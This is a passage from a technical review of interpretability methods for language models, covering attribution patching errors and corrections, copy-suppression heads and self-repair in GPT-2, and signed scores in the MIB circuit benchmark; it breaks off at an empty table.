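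AtP\* scores don't show the sign of a component's effect. GradDrop averages absolute values, and even without GradDrop, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute estimates over prompts. A component that helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the other half can therefore rank high although its average measured effect is near zero. They also give no evidence on how closely the estimated sizes match the measured ones. They use the ranking to choose which components to patch, then rely on the measured effects. To check for large effects the ranking might have missed, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate an upper bound on the effect of any single one.

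### Two tokens with the same value

A gradient can also vanish because a head attends to two tokens that carry the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens. The head's attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens' values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Removing either of the first two attention scores leaves the output at 1, because softmax weights add up to 1 and the lost weight moves to the other token. The output changes only if both scores are removed, so the two tokens act as inputs to an OR gate inside a single head.

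The gradient shows the same thing. Let s be the attention weights and let g_j be the sensitivity of the output to weight j. The gradient with respect to attention score j is

s_j · Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

Every term is zero if all tokens with a sizable weight have the same g. Edin and colleagues found cases close to this in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on cut-offs they chose only to keep the number of cases manageable.

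Saturation can make a gradient estimate differ from the measured effect, but in this case both are zero when only one attention score is patched. Edin and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together. Their method, GIM, approximates this effect by flattening the softmax during the backward pass.

GIM also corrects double counting in products. Suppose a query is 4X, a key is 5X, and X is 3, so their product is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting X to 0 lowers the product by 180. The gradient at X = 3 is 120, which gives an estimate of 3 × 120 = 360, because it counts the change in X once through the query and again through the key. GIM divides the gradient by 2, which brings the estimate to 180. The GIM paper acknowledges that this is crude when a component feeds the query and the key unequally. The correction also depends on the direction of the patch. The gradient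 at X = 0 is zero, so the estimate for a patch from 0 to 3 is still zero after halving.

Edin and colleagues say that the joint effect is the right one to estimate if the patch would change several interacting scores, and the single effect if it would not. For a component in an early layer, it is hard to know which later scores will change, and GIM assumes that all of them do.

### Gradients from more than one point

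Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. On the curve 3a² − 2a, the slope rises from −2 to +4 as a goes from 0 to 1, and its average of +1 equals the measured effect. If only one component moves and the metric is smooth, the estimate approaches the measured effect as the number of points grows. However, each component needs its own series of passes.

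Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) made this practical in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* by blending the input embeddings of the two prompts. They computed the gradients for all 32,491 connections of GPT-2 small at each of five blends. The method also works with KL divergence, because the gradient at a blended input isn't zero. But a blend changes every component at once, so the scores include interactions between components and won't necessarily approach the effect of patching one connection alone.

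A single gradient at the midpoint takes less compute. It gives exactly +1, the true effect, on the curve 3a² − 2a. On the curve 1 − e^(−3a), where the true effect is +0.95, it gives +0.67, which is 0.28 too low. Averaging the estimates from the two ends gives +1.57, which is 0.62 too high. Tanyel and Ayvaz derive the general pattern: if a prompt set contains each pair in both directions, the average error of ordinary attribution patching is about twice that of midpoint gradients and has the opposite sign. They also found that midpoint estimates at the last state before the output were close to the effect of swapping the whole activation.

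Relevance patching (*RelP*, 2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from relevance propagation, a family of rules for passing an output score backwards through a network. According to Edin and colleagues, one earlier method of this kind treats attention weights and the rescaling factors of normalisation layers as constants. This avoids some misleading gradients but discards any effect that passes through the attention weights. Across eight models on the indirect object task, *RelP* reports that relevance patching agrees more closely with measured effects than attribution patching does, mainly for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

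### Estimating the error itself

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. Let δ be the change in activation, g the gradient at the starting point, and H the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes. Then

measured effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The attribution patching estimate is g · δ, and its leading error term is ½ δᵀHδ. The rest of the error is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ and L is an upper bound on how quickly the Hessian H changes along the patch.

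Some earlier corrections to gradient estimates used the curvature close to the patched component, such as that of a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and that the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting estimates with the local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, larger than those of the uncorrected estimates.

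To flag doubtful estimates, they divide the size of the quadratic term by the size of the estimate:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. If the score is 0.3 and the remainder is small, the true effect is between 0.7 and 1.3 times the estimate. If the score is 1, the true effect is about twice the estimate when the quadratic term has the same sign as the estimate, and about zero when it has the opposite sign. If the score is above 1 and the quadratic term has the opposite sign, the true effect also has the opposite sign from the estimate.

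The score leaves out the sign of the quadratic term, but the sign matters when the term is added to the estimate. Computing the full Hessian would take far too much compute, but the Hessian-vector product Hδ can be computed directly by differentiating g · δ, which takes one more backward pass.

It is less clear how much computation these corrections require for many components. Zhang and Wang describe getting the corrections for all components from one shared product. Such a product also contains terms for the interactions between components, so it matches the correction for patching one component alone only if those terms are small.

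The remainder also matters when a patch is large. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps, computes a new gradient and quadratic term at the start of each, and adds the results. This reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². The table applies the methods to the two invented curves.

| Method | 3a² − 2a, from 0 to 1 | 1 − e^(−a), from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | +1 | +0.95 |
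| Attribution patching (denoising) | −2 | +3 |
| One-step correction | +1 | −1.5 |
| Five-step correction | +1 | +0.88 |

The reliability score is 1.5 for both curves, but the one-step correction fixes the sign of the estimate for 3a² − 2a and makes a correct sign wrong for 1 − e^(−a). The second curve flattens much sooner than you would expect from its initial curvature. A high score is therefore a reason to measure the effect, or at least to estimate it using several steps.

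### How well the correction works

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The next table shows some of their results for attention heads. Each error is an average over the five heads with the largest measured effects, given as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
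|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.4% | 0.6% | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

For Pythia-410M on the indirect object task, the one-step correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the expansion around the starting point becomes inaccurate. Five steps brought the error only about 4 percentage points below that of attribution patching.

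The errors on factual recall hardly fell with any method, and curvature may not be the main reason. Integrated gradients, moving one component at a time, should approach the measured effect as the number of steps increases. Yet for Pythia-410M on the indirect object task, the error rose from 17.3% with 10 steps to 18.5% with 35. Some of the remaining error probably has a source other than curvature, such as a difference between the quantity measured and the quantity the gradients estimate.

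Integrated gradients has no results for Llama-3.1-8B because each task would take about 25 days on one GPU. With 1,024 heads and 10 steps, the method needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt. GIM, which does well on a circuit benchmark, had larger errors than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This is expected because GIM is designed to estimate joint effects, and this test measures single ones.

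Most estimates are much more accurate than those for the top five heads. For the median head in four models, attribution patching was off by 4% to 7%, and the one-step correction reduced the error to between 0.5% and 1.3%. The median error was 33% to 35% for neurons patched before their activation function, but 4% to 6% for neurons patched after it, where the activation function's nonlinearity no longer affects the estimate.

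A median can hide errors on the components that matter most. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, labeled L4H11 in the paper, had a measured effect of 0.765 on the indirect object task and ranked 7th of the 144 heads. Attribution patching gave it 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 26 heads, the size of the published circuit, would have missed it by one place. The one-step correction raised its rank to 12th and its estimate to 0.404, still little more than half the measured effect. The reliability score of (0.404 − 0.174) / 0.174 = 1.32 correctly flagged the head.

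The score produces many false alarms. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. Out of 1,000 estimates, the score would flag about 400, of which about 144 would be bad, and it would miss about 18 other bad estimates. The score works much better if we leave out the quarter of components with the smallest effects, so many false alarms probably come from estimates near zero, where the score divides by a very small number.

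### Learning from a few measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses measured effects to correct the estimates for unpatched components. On a single prompt, many of the errors in the estimates have the same sign. The paper's method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components, some with high estimates and some with low ones, and adds the sample's median error to all the unmeasured estimates. It uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

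With 256 measurements per layer on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, the method had 17% to 26% less error than using the same compute to measure only the components with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The sample has to represent ordinary components, because the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings when Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the components with the largest estimates.

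Adding the same amount to every unmeasured estimate can reduce the average error but make some signs wrong. If the method adds 0.002, an estimate of −0.001 becomes +0.001, whether or not the component helps. The sign of a small corrected estimate is therefore weak evidence. This matters little for finding the largest effects, since the method measures those anyway.

Errors in a component's gradient estimates also tend to recur across prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues measured effects on calibration prompts and used each component's average error to correct its average estimate on new prompts, without any patching on the new prompts. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% and 79% in two models on factual recall, but increased it by 52% on the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect selection bias, because they measured each component on the calibration prompts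 where its estimate was large, and its errors there may not be typical.

Choosing which components to patch depends on the size of the errors in their gradient estimates, but correcting the estimates for the rest also requires the sign of the errors. Suppose the estimate for one component is 0.5 too high on half the prompts and 0.5 too low on the other half. Its average error is zero, so no constant correction will help, but the component is a good candidate for patching because each estimate is far off. If another component's estimate is always 0.2 too low, adding 0.2 corrects it without further measurement. A constant correction improves an average estimate only if it moves the estimate toward the measured average and is less than twice the size of the average error.

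Even a perfect gradient estimate would only reproduce the patching result, which Zhang and colleagues point out depends on the chosen intervention and metric. It would still give head 9.6 of GPT-2 small opposite signs for denoising and noising when the corrupted prompts use unrelated names, and give head 0.10 a negative score when noise corrupts the prompt.

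## What heads with negative scores do

A negative score means that a component's clean value lowered the metric on one set of prompts. To learn what the component does, researchers have to examine what it reads, what it writes and how it behaves on other text. They have done this most thoroughly for two attention heads in GPT-2 small.

### Two heads that write against the right name

Wang and colleagues found heads 10.7 and 11.10 in the same path patching experiment that revealed the Name Mover Heads. Patching a head's direct path to the logits sharply lowered the logit difference for the three Name Mover Heads but sharply raised it for 10.7 and 11.10, so their clean outputs had been lowering the logit for "Mary" relative to the other name.

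Wang and colleagues then repeated the copying test they had used on the Name Mover Heads, this time checking whether the attended name was among the five tokens whose logits the head lowered most. For the Negative Name Mover Heads, it was in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. These heads therefore copy with the sign reversed, lowering the logit of the name they attend to.

The size of each head's effect depends on whether the other head is present. The table gives the average logit difference when only the 26-head circuit is active.

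| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 or 3.10 |
| 11.10 | 3.13 |
| 10.7 | 3.27 |
| Both | 4.07 |

The first row has two values because the list of removals in *Interpretability in the Wild* implies a logit difference of 2.62 for the complete circuit, while its faithfulness result implies 3.10. Removing head 10.7 raises the logit difference by 0.94 if head 11.10 is already gone, but by at most 0.65 if the circuit is complete. Removing head 11.10 raises it by 0.80 if head 10.7 is already gone, and by at most 0.51 otherwise. Scoring the heads separately therefore understates the effect of each.

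Wang and colleagues guessed that the two Negative Name Mover Heads help the model hedge, since a confident mistake produces a high loss in training. They also ran the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where the correct next token is again a copy of an earlier one, and the heads opposed that token too. This suggested that their role does not depend on names.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, looked for that role in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They propose that head 10.7 mainly does one thing, in three steps:

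1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love" again.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In the indirect object task, the Name Mover Heads carry out the first step by predicting "Mary". Head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The rule that helps with "war" hurts performance here because the right answer in this task is always a word copied from the sentence. On prompts where repeating a word is a mistake, the same behavior would give the head a positive score.

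McDougall and colleagues tested the steps separately. To test the third step, they used the weights to calculate how the head would change the logits if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most. In real text, this held for 78% of the cases in which a token received more than a tenth of the head's attention. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

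In the second step, they gave the head a query containing only the direction that predicts a particular token, then calculated how strongly the head would attend to each token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it would attend most strongly to the predicted token. The match was much weaker when the query represented an input token instead of a predicted one. A head that only attended to repeats of the current word would have shown the opposite pattern.

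They also checked real examples, sampled from the 5% of positions where the head had its greatest effect, among those where removing it made the prediction worse. In 80% of the sample, a word from the context was among the model's top ten predictions, and the head attended strongly to that word and lowered its logit.

### How much of the head this explains

The main test deletes everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, it keeps the head's output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model is predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowers the token's own logit. The share explained is

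1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (KL divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

Both divergences are measured from the model's normal output. The result was 76.9%, and it rose to 88.1% on the 1% of positions where removing the head changed the output most.

That figure depends on the metric and on how strict the test is. When McDougall and colleagues used the absolute change in loss instead of KL divergence, the share was 45%. Many late heads that are not negative heads also scored above 50% with KL divergence, so a fairly high score is easy to get. A stricter version of the test calculated the head's attention only from the directions that predict each token. It recovered 25%, or 61% after the researchers added related word forms and fitted a scale and an offset for every token. What the head writes is therefore better understood than when it attends, and McDougall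 and colleagues say they can't predict exactly when or how strongly it will act.

Even so, this is much stronger evidence than the sign of a score alone. The weights, the attention and the behaviour on ordinary text all support the same mechanism, which predicts the negative score on the indirect object task.

### A head that hurts the task and helps the model

Language models are trained to minimise loss, the average of −log(probability given to the actual next token). On OpenWebText, removing head 10.7's direct effect raised the loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03, which is equivalent to giving each actual next token about 1% less probability. The head therefore makes the model slightly better overall, even though it opposes the right answer in the indirect object task.

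The average effect doesn't show how often a head makes the prediction worse. Head 10.7 worsened the prediction at almost as many positions as it improved it. This isn't limited to negative heads, since most heads in layers 9 to 11 had a harmful direct effect at more than a quarter of positions. A researcher could probably find a negative score for nearly any of these heads by choosing a narrow enough set of prompts.

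McDougall and colleagues also looked at calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Head 10.7 spreads probability over more tokens, whereas most heads concentrate it, and it reduces overconfidence more than any other head. That fits the hedging guess, but suppressing copied words would reduce confidence anyway, so better calibration may be a by-product. The paper also contradicts itself. It reports that removing the head turns the model from overconfident to underconfident, but removing a head that reduces overconfidence should increase overconfidence.

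Why such heads form in training is an open question. McDougall and colleagues suggest two explanations besides calibration. The heads may correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or they may offset GPT-2's tendency to predict the current token again, which arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. The second can't be the whole explanation, because weaker copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

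Across several model families, heads that opposed the right name also tended to oppose the right continuation of repeated random tokens. Earlier researchers had described the second behaviour separately, and McDougall and colleagues call it anti-induction. Someone who studied only one of the two tasks would have thought the head was specialised for it. In their preprint, McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention test on every head of GPT-2 medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three most negative on the indirect object task.

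The pattern is weaker in larger models. In the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama-2, the copy suppression heads had much smaller direct effects, and on the indirect object task the heads did not divide into positive and negative ones. The detailed account covers only one head in a 2019 model, so a negative head in a current model may work quite differently.

### Suppressors and backups in self-repair

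Copy suppression also helps to explain why removing an important head can have so little effect. When Wang and colleagues disabled the Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, and the direct effects of the Negative Name Mover Heads became less negative. Because the model no longer had a strong prediction of "Mary" to suppress, 10.7 stopped suppressing it, and its direct effect even turned positive.

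McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair this accounts for. If a later component contributes x to the logit difference before the removal and y after it, its share of the repair is (y − x) divided by the sum of (y − x) over all later components. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%. In a separate check, the researchers replaced what the two heads receive from the Name Mover Heads with values from a sentence of unrelated names. Both heads normally attend more to "Mary" than to "John". After the replacement, the difference was 0.08 for 10.7 and almost zero for 11.10.

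Backup Name Mover Heads contribute to the repair in the opposite way:

| | When a Name Mover Head predicts a name | When it is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Attends more to the name and lowers its logit | Attends less, so lowers it less |
| Backup head | Attends less to the name | Attends more, so raises its logit |

Both changes raise the logit of "Mary" after the removal, but only one comes from a head that takes over the lost work. The backup heads also differ from one another. Wang and colleagues chose eight, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Before the removal, four of the eight behaved much like Name Mover Heads, two copied both names equally, and one mostly copied "John".

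Researchers only partly understand what triggers these changes. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the Name Mover Heads' output that directly predicts "Mary", most backup heads hardly changed. Some other part of that output must control them, but nobody has identified it. Head 10.7's preference for "Mary" over "John" also depended on this other part, slightly more than on the part that predicts "Mary".

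Other heads can also compensate for the loss of a negative head. Head 10.7 writes to the logits and also lowers the prediction that head 11.10 would otherwise act on, so 11.10 suppresses more when 10.7 is removed. This is consistent with each head having a larger effect in the circuit once the other is removed.

### The Hydra effect and its limits

McGrath and colleagues found the same two kinds of response when they studied self-repair in whole layers, which they called the Hydra effect. In their examples, when they replaced the output of one attention layer, one later attention layer contributed more, while the others barely changed. The late MLP layers, which normally push down the model's top prediction, pushed it down less. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of the network and so favors networks with backup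 components, but the model McGrath and colleagues used had been trained without dropout.

Their average of roughly 70% repair doesn't work as a general correction factor. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary text, a million tokens of it in the case of Pythia-1B. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

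If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A patching experiment would measure only the 0.2 drop, so the head would look less than half as important as it does from its direct effect.

Many late heads showed some repair on average, but the amount ranged across tokens from close to zero to more than the original effect. When repair exceeds the original effect, removing a head that directly supports the correct token raises that token's logit, so the head gets a negative score.

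Some of the repair doesn't come from any later head or MLP layer. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains is scaled up:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and we remove a head that contributes 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. If S/S′ is 1.05, the logit changes by 0.75 − 0.525 = +0.225, and the helpful head appears harmful. The logit difference is less affected by rescaling because it is usually much smaller than the logit. With a logit difference of 3.56, the change at 1.05 would be −0.35, which is negative as expected.

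Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair of direct effects to this rescaling. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, S/S′ was above 1 in 91% of cases when the replacement output came from other text, 99% with the mean and 100% with zeros. For another head in the last layer, where rescaling was the only possible source of repair, replacing the output with zeros could raise the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

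They trace another part of the repair to a small set of neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote. When there is less to erase, these neurons subtract less, much as head 10.7 does. The neurons differ between prompts, so a list of suppressors from one prompt may not apply to another.

### Character counting

Researchers now also use suppression to explain mistakes. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, published in April 2026, examines why models with 2 to 9 billion parameters do so badly at counting letters, as in "The number of 'p's in 'apple' is". When the right answer was 1, 2 or 3, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Yet a linear classifier could predict the right count from the activations at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers. The study concludes that a "negative circuit" in the last layers suppresses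 the right answer.

The main evidence comes from about 100 prompts that the models got wrong. The study converts the residual stream at each layer into probabilities and subtracts the probability of the right answer from that of the model's final answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap widened by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last MLP layer, 9 in the last attention layer and 8 in the last MLP layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP layer accounted for nearly all of the widening, about 7.5 points.

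The gap can grow without anything acting against the right answer. Suppose the three counts have probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, the second is right, and a layer doubles all the differences between their logits. The probabilities become 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. The gap between the top answer and the right one has grown from 0.07 to 0.15, but the right answer's probability has fallen by only 0.01. The layer has only made the model more confident in its existing ranking.

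The study also reports that one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B had a normalised patching effect of about −0.10 to −0.15, which the study presents as support for suppression. But the patching experiment used only pairs in which the model favoured the right answer on the clean prompt. A head that dampens whichever answer the model favours would have a negative score on those prompts. On prompts the model gets wrong, the same head would help by dampening the wrong answer.

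Patching also wouldn't detect the simplest explanation for Qwen's mistakes, which is that the model answers "1" nearly every time. A component that always adds the same amount to the logit of "1" has the same output on the clean and corrupted prompts, so its patching effect is zero.

The study has several kinds of evidence that the models encode the count, but it infers that particular components suppress the count only from the sign of their patching scores. It reports no experiment that removes those components on the failed prompts. If they override a correct answer, removing them should raise accuracy well above a third.

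Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu have stronger evidence for the opposing units they found in larger models, because those units' contributions followed the neurons they oppose. This is evidence of what drives the units, but not of what purpose the opposition serves.

### Four readings of a negative score

After a single patching experiment, a negative score is open to at least four readings:

- **Useful suppression.** The component follows a rule that lowers the right answer here but improves predictions elsewhere.
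- **Response.** The component opposes whatever an earlier component writes, right or wrong.
- **Competition.** The component supports another answer. The backup head that mostly copies "John" would lower the logit difference in this way without acting on "Mary" at all.
- **Artefact.** The score comes from the setup, as with rescaling after zero replacement, or the negative score that noise gives to the helpful head 0.10.

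The first two are compatible, and head 10.7 fits both. Different tests separate the readings in each pair:

| Readings | Test that separates them |
|---|---|
| Useful suppression or response | Change the earlier component and see whether the negative one follows, which shows a response. Then remove the negative one on ordinary text. If the loss rises, its work is useful as well. |
| Useful suppression or competition | Split the direct effect by answer, measuring each logit against the vocabulary's average. Suppression lowers the right answer, while competition raises a rival. |
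| Useful suppression or artefact | Repeat the patch with other corrupted prompts and replacement values, and check that the component also writes against the right answer in an unpatched run. |
| Response or competition | Use prompts on which the earlier component favours a wrong answer. A response now lowers that answer, while a competitor goes on supporting its own. |
| Response or artefact | Compare unpatched prompts on which the earlier component is naturally strong or weak. A real response varies with it, with no intervention to cause the change. |
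| Competition or artefact | Remove the component on unaltered prompts that the model gets wrong. If it was supporting the rival, the model should choose that rival less often, whichever reasonable replacement value is used. |

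## Signed scores in benchmarks and under resampling

Researchers rarely study a component as closely as McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7. More often, they score every connection in a model, rank the connections by score, and present the top-ranked ones as a circuit. The sign of a score then helps determine whether a connection is included.

### From a ranking to a circuit

Ranking by signed score puts the connections that most favour the clean answer first and those that most oppose it last. Ranking by absolute value puts the largest effects first, regardless of sign. A small circuit built by signed score therefore leaves out a strong negative head that ranking by absolute value would include early.

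The highest-scoring connections may not form a path from the input to the output. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes a greedy search that avoids this problem by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring connection that leads into the circuit so far.

MIB is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits on fixed models and prompts. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). There are four tasks:

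- The indirect object task. In the corrupted prompts, a third name replaces the second "John".
- Addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt states the answer.
- ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy part and a harder one.

GPT-2 small takes part only in the indirect object task, since it answers just 6% of the colour questions correctly.

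To test a circuit, the experimenter replaces everything outside it with activations from the corrupted prompt and measures the logit difference, m. Faithfulness is then

f = (m of the circuit − m of the empty circuit) / (m of the full model − m of the empty circuit)

The empty circuit takes all its activations from the corrupted prompt. If m is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 1 for the empty circuit, f is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 2/3. The definition that Miller and colleagues examined doesn't subtract the empty circuit's value, so it would give 3/4.

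Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had used faithfulness for two purposes: finding the parts that improve performance, and finding every part with a measurable effect. They therefore compute f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways:

- The **circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and the circuits come from a ranking by signed score.
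- The **circuit-model distance (CMD)** is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best, and the circuits come from a ranking by absolute value.

Large circuits contribute most to both areas because the horizontal axis is the share of connections. The circuit with half of the connections has 40% of the weight, while all the circuits with 5% or less together have about 7%. If every circuit except the full model recovered nothing, CPR would be 0.25 and CMD 0.75, which are exactly the scores random rankings get in GPT-2 small.

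CPR has no upper limit. In GPT-2 small, exact patching of each connection gave a CPR of 2.30. The full model contributes 0.25 of that, so the average of f over the smaller circuits, weighted as in CPR, was about 2.7. These circuits prefer the right name far more strongly than the full model does, as we would expect if they leave out the connections that weaken this preference.

### Exact effects did not always give the best circuits

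Exact patching gave the best circuits in GPT-2 small but not in Qwen-2.5, even though gradient methods only estimate the effects that exact patching measures. Each cell below gives CMD first and CPR second.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, colour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
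| Integrated gradients, blended inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Trained mask | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |

Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for why exact patching wasn't the best method. It takes so long that they ran it on fewer prompts. It also measures each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of replacing many at once. They add that the trained mask, which considers many connections together, wasn't the best method either.

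Another test casts doubt on the first explanation. Mueller and colleagues trained a six-layer model to use a known circuit, so they could check each ranking of connections against that circuit. Exact patching ranked a true connection above a false one in only 28% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Noise from a small sample should pull that figure towards 50%, so the error was probably more systematic.

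Sign may matter in the scores for Qwen-2.5 on the indirect object task. With attribution patching, ranking by absolute value gave a CMD of 0.15, far better than random, but ranking by signed score gave a CPR of 0.26, slightly worse than random. Attribution patching seems to find connections that matter but get many of their signs wrong. With exact patching, ranking by signed score gave a CPR of 1.21, much better than random, but ranking by absolute value gave a poor CMD. This could happen if exact patching correctly detects negative connections.

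### Whether CMD penalises correct signs

Edin and colleagues object that CMD can make a method look worse for scoring a component correctly. If a method correctly gives a negative component a large score, ranking by absolute value adds that component to the circuit early, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD.

We can test the objection with four components that have additive effects of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6, which sum to the full model's faithfulness of 1. For simplicity, the last two columns show averages over the four circuit sizes instead of areas.

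| Order of entry | f with 1, 2, 3 and 4 components | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed score: 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, −0.6 | 0.7, 1.2, 1.6, 1.0 | 1.125 | 0.275 |
| Absolute value: 0.7, −0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mixed: 0.7, 0.5, −0.6, 0.4 | 0.7, 1.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.225 |

A method that measures all four effects perfectly gets a CMD of 0.40. If another method misses the negative component and scores it 0, that component enters last and CMD improves to 0.275. The objection is therefore correct for this example, since a method can improve its CMD by missing a real effect.

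If a third method gives the negative component +0.6 instead of −0.6, its CMD is still 0.40 because the absolute value is the same, but its CPR drops from 1.125 to 0.60. Only CPR therefore reveals the wrong sign. It doesn't separate the first two methods, though, since both put the negative component last and get 1.125.

The penalty depends on the order in which the effects are added. With effects of 1.5, 0.1 and −0.6, ranking by absolute value gives f = 1.5, 0.9 and 1.0, for a CMD of 0.20. Ranking by signed score gives f = 1.5, 1.6 and 1.0, for a CMD of 0.37. Adding the negative component early lowers the CMD here because it corrects a circuit that had already overshot. The problem is ranking by absolute value, which can add a large negative component before the positive ones it offsets. Measuring the distance from 1 is still a reasonable way to test whether a circuit behaves like the model,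 and the mixed order in the table gets the lowest CMD of the three.

The objection also affects how to read the results of GIM, the gradient method of Edin and colleagues. Its average CPR was 2.13, against 1.56 for integrated gradients with blended inputs, but the two were about equal on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at telling negative components from positive ones. As the example shows, either better signs or a better ordering of the positive components would produce this pattern. Comparing GIM's signs with measured effects would test their suggestion more directly. A high CPR also doesn't imply accurate estimates of single effects, since GIM's errors on those were usually larger than plain attribution patching's.

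### Dropping connections with unstable signs

A score's sign can also change with the choice of prompts. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), an entry in the BlackboxNLP workshop's competition on MIB, looks for such changes by computing integrated-gradient scores on ten samples of prompts. In GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, 9.1% of connections had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. In Qwen-2.5 on the colour questions, 6.5% did. These shares include any connection whose average score exceeds 0.000001 in absolute value, so many of the unstable ones may have almost no effect.

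Their filter uses bootstrapping, a standard way to estimate sampling error. From N prompts, they draw N at random with replacement, so that some prompts appear twice and others not at all, and recompute the scores. After ten such draws, they calculate an interval for each connection:

mean score ± 1.96 × (standard deviation over the draws) / √10

The filter keeps a connection only if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on the positive or the negative side.

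This is a lenient test. The standard deviation over bootstrap draws already estimates the sampling error of the score, so dividing by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow to reflect that error. For example, a connection with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.12 has an interval from 0.03 to 0.17. With a threshold of zero, the filter keeps this connection, although about one draw in five would give it a negative score (assuming a normal distribution).

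The next table shows what the filter did by itself on the validation prompts.

| Model and task | CPR before | CPR after | CMD before | CMD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
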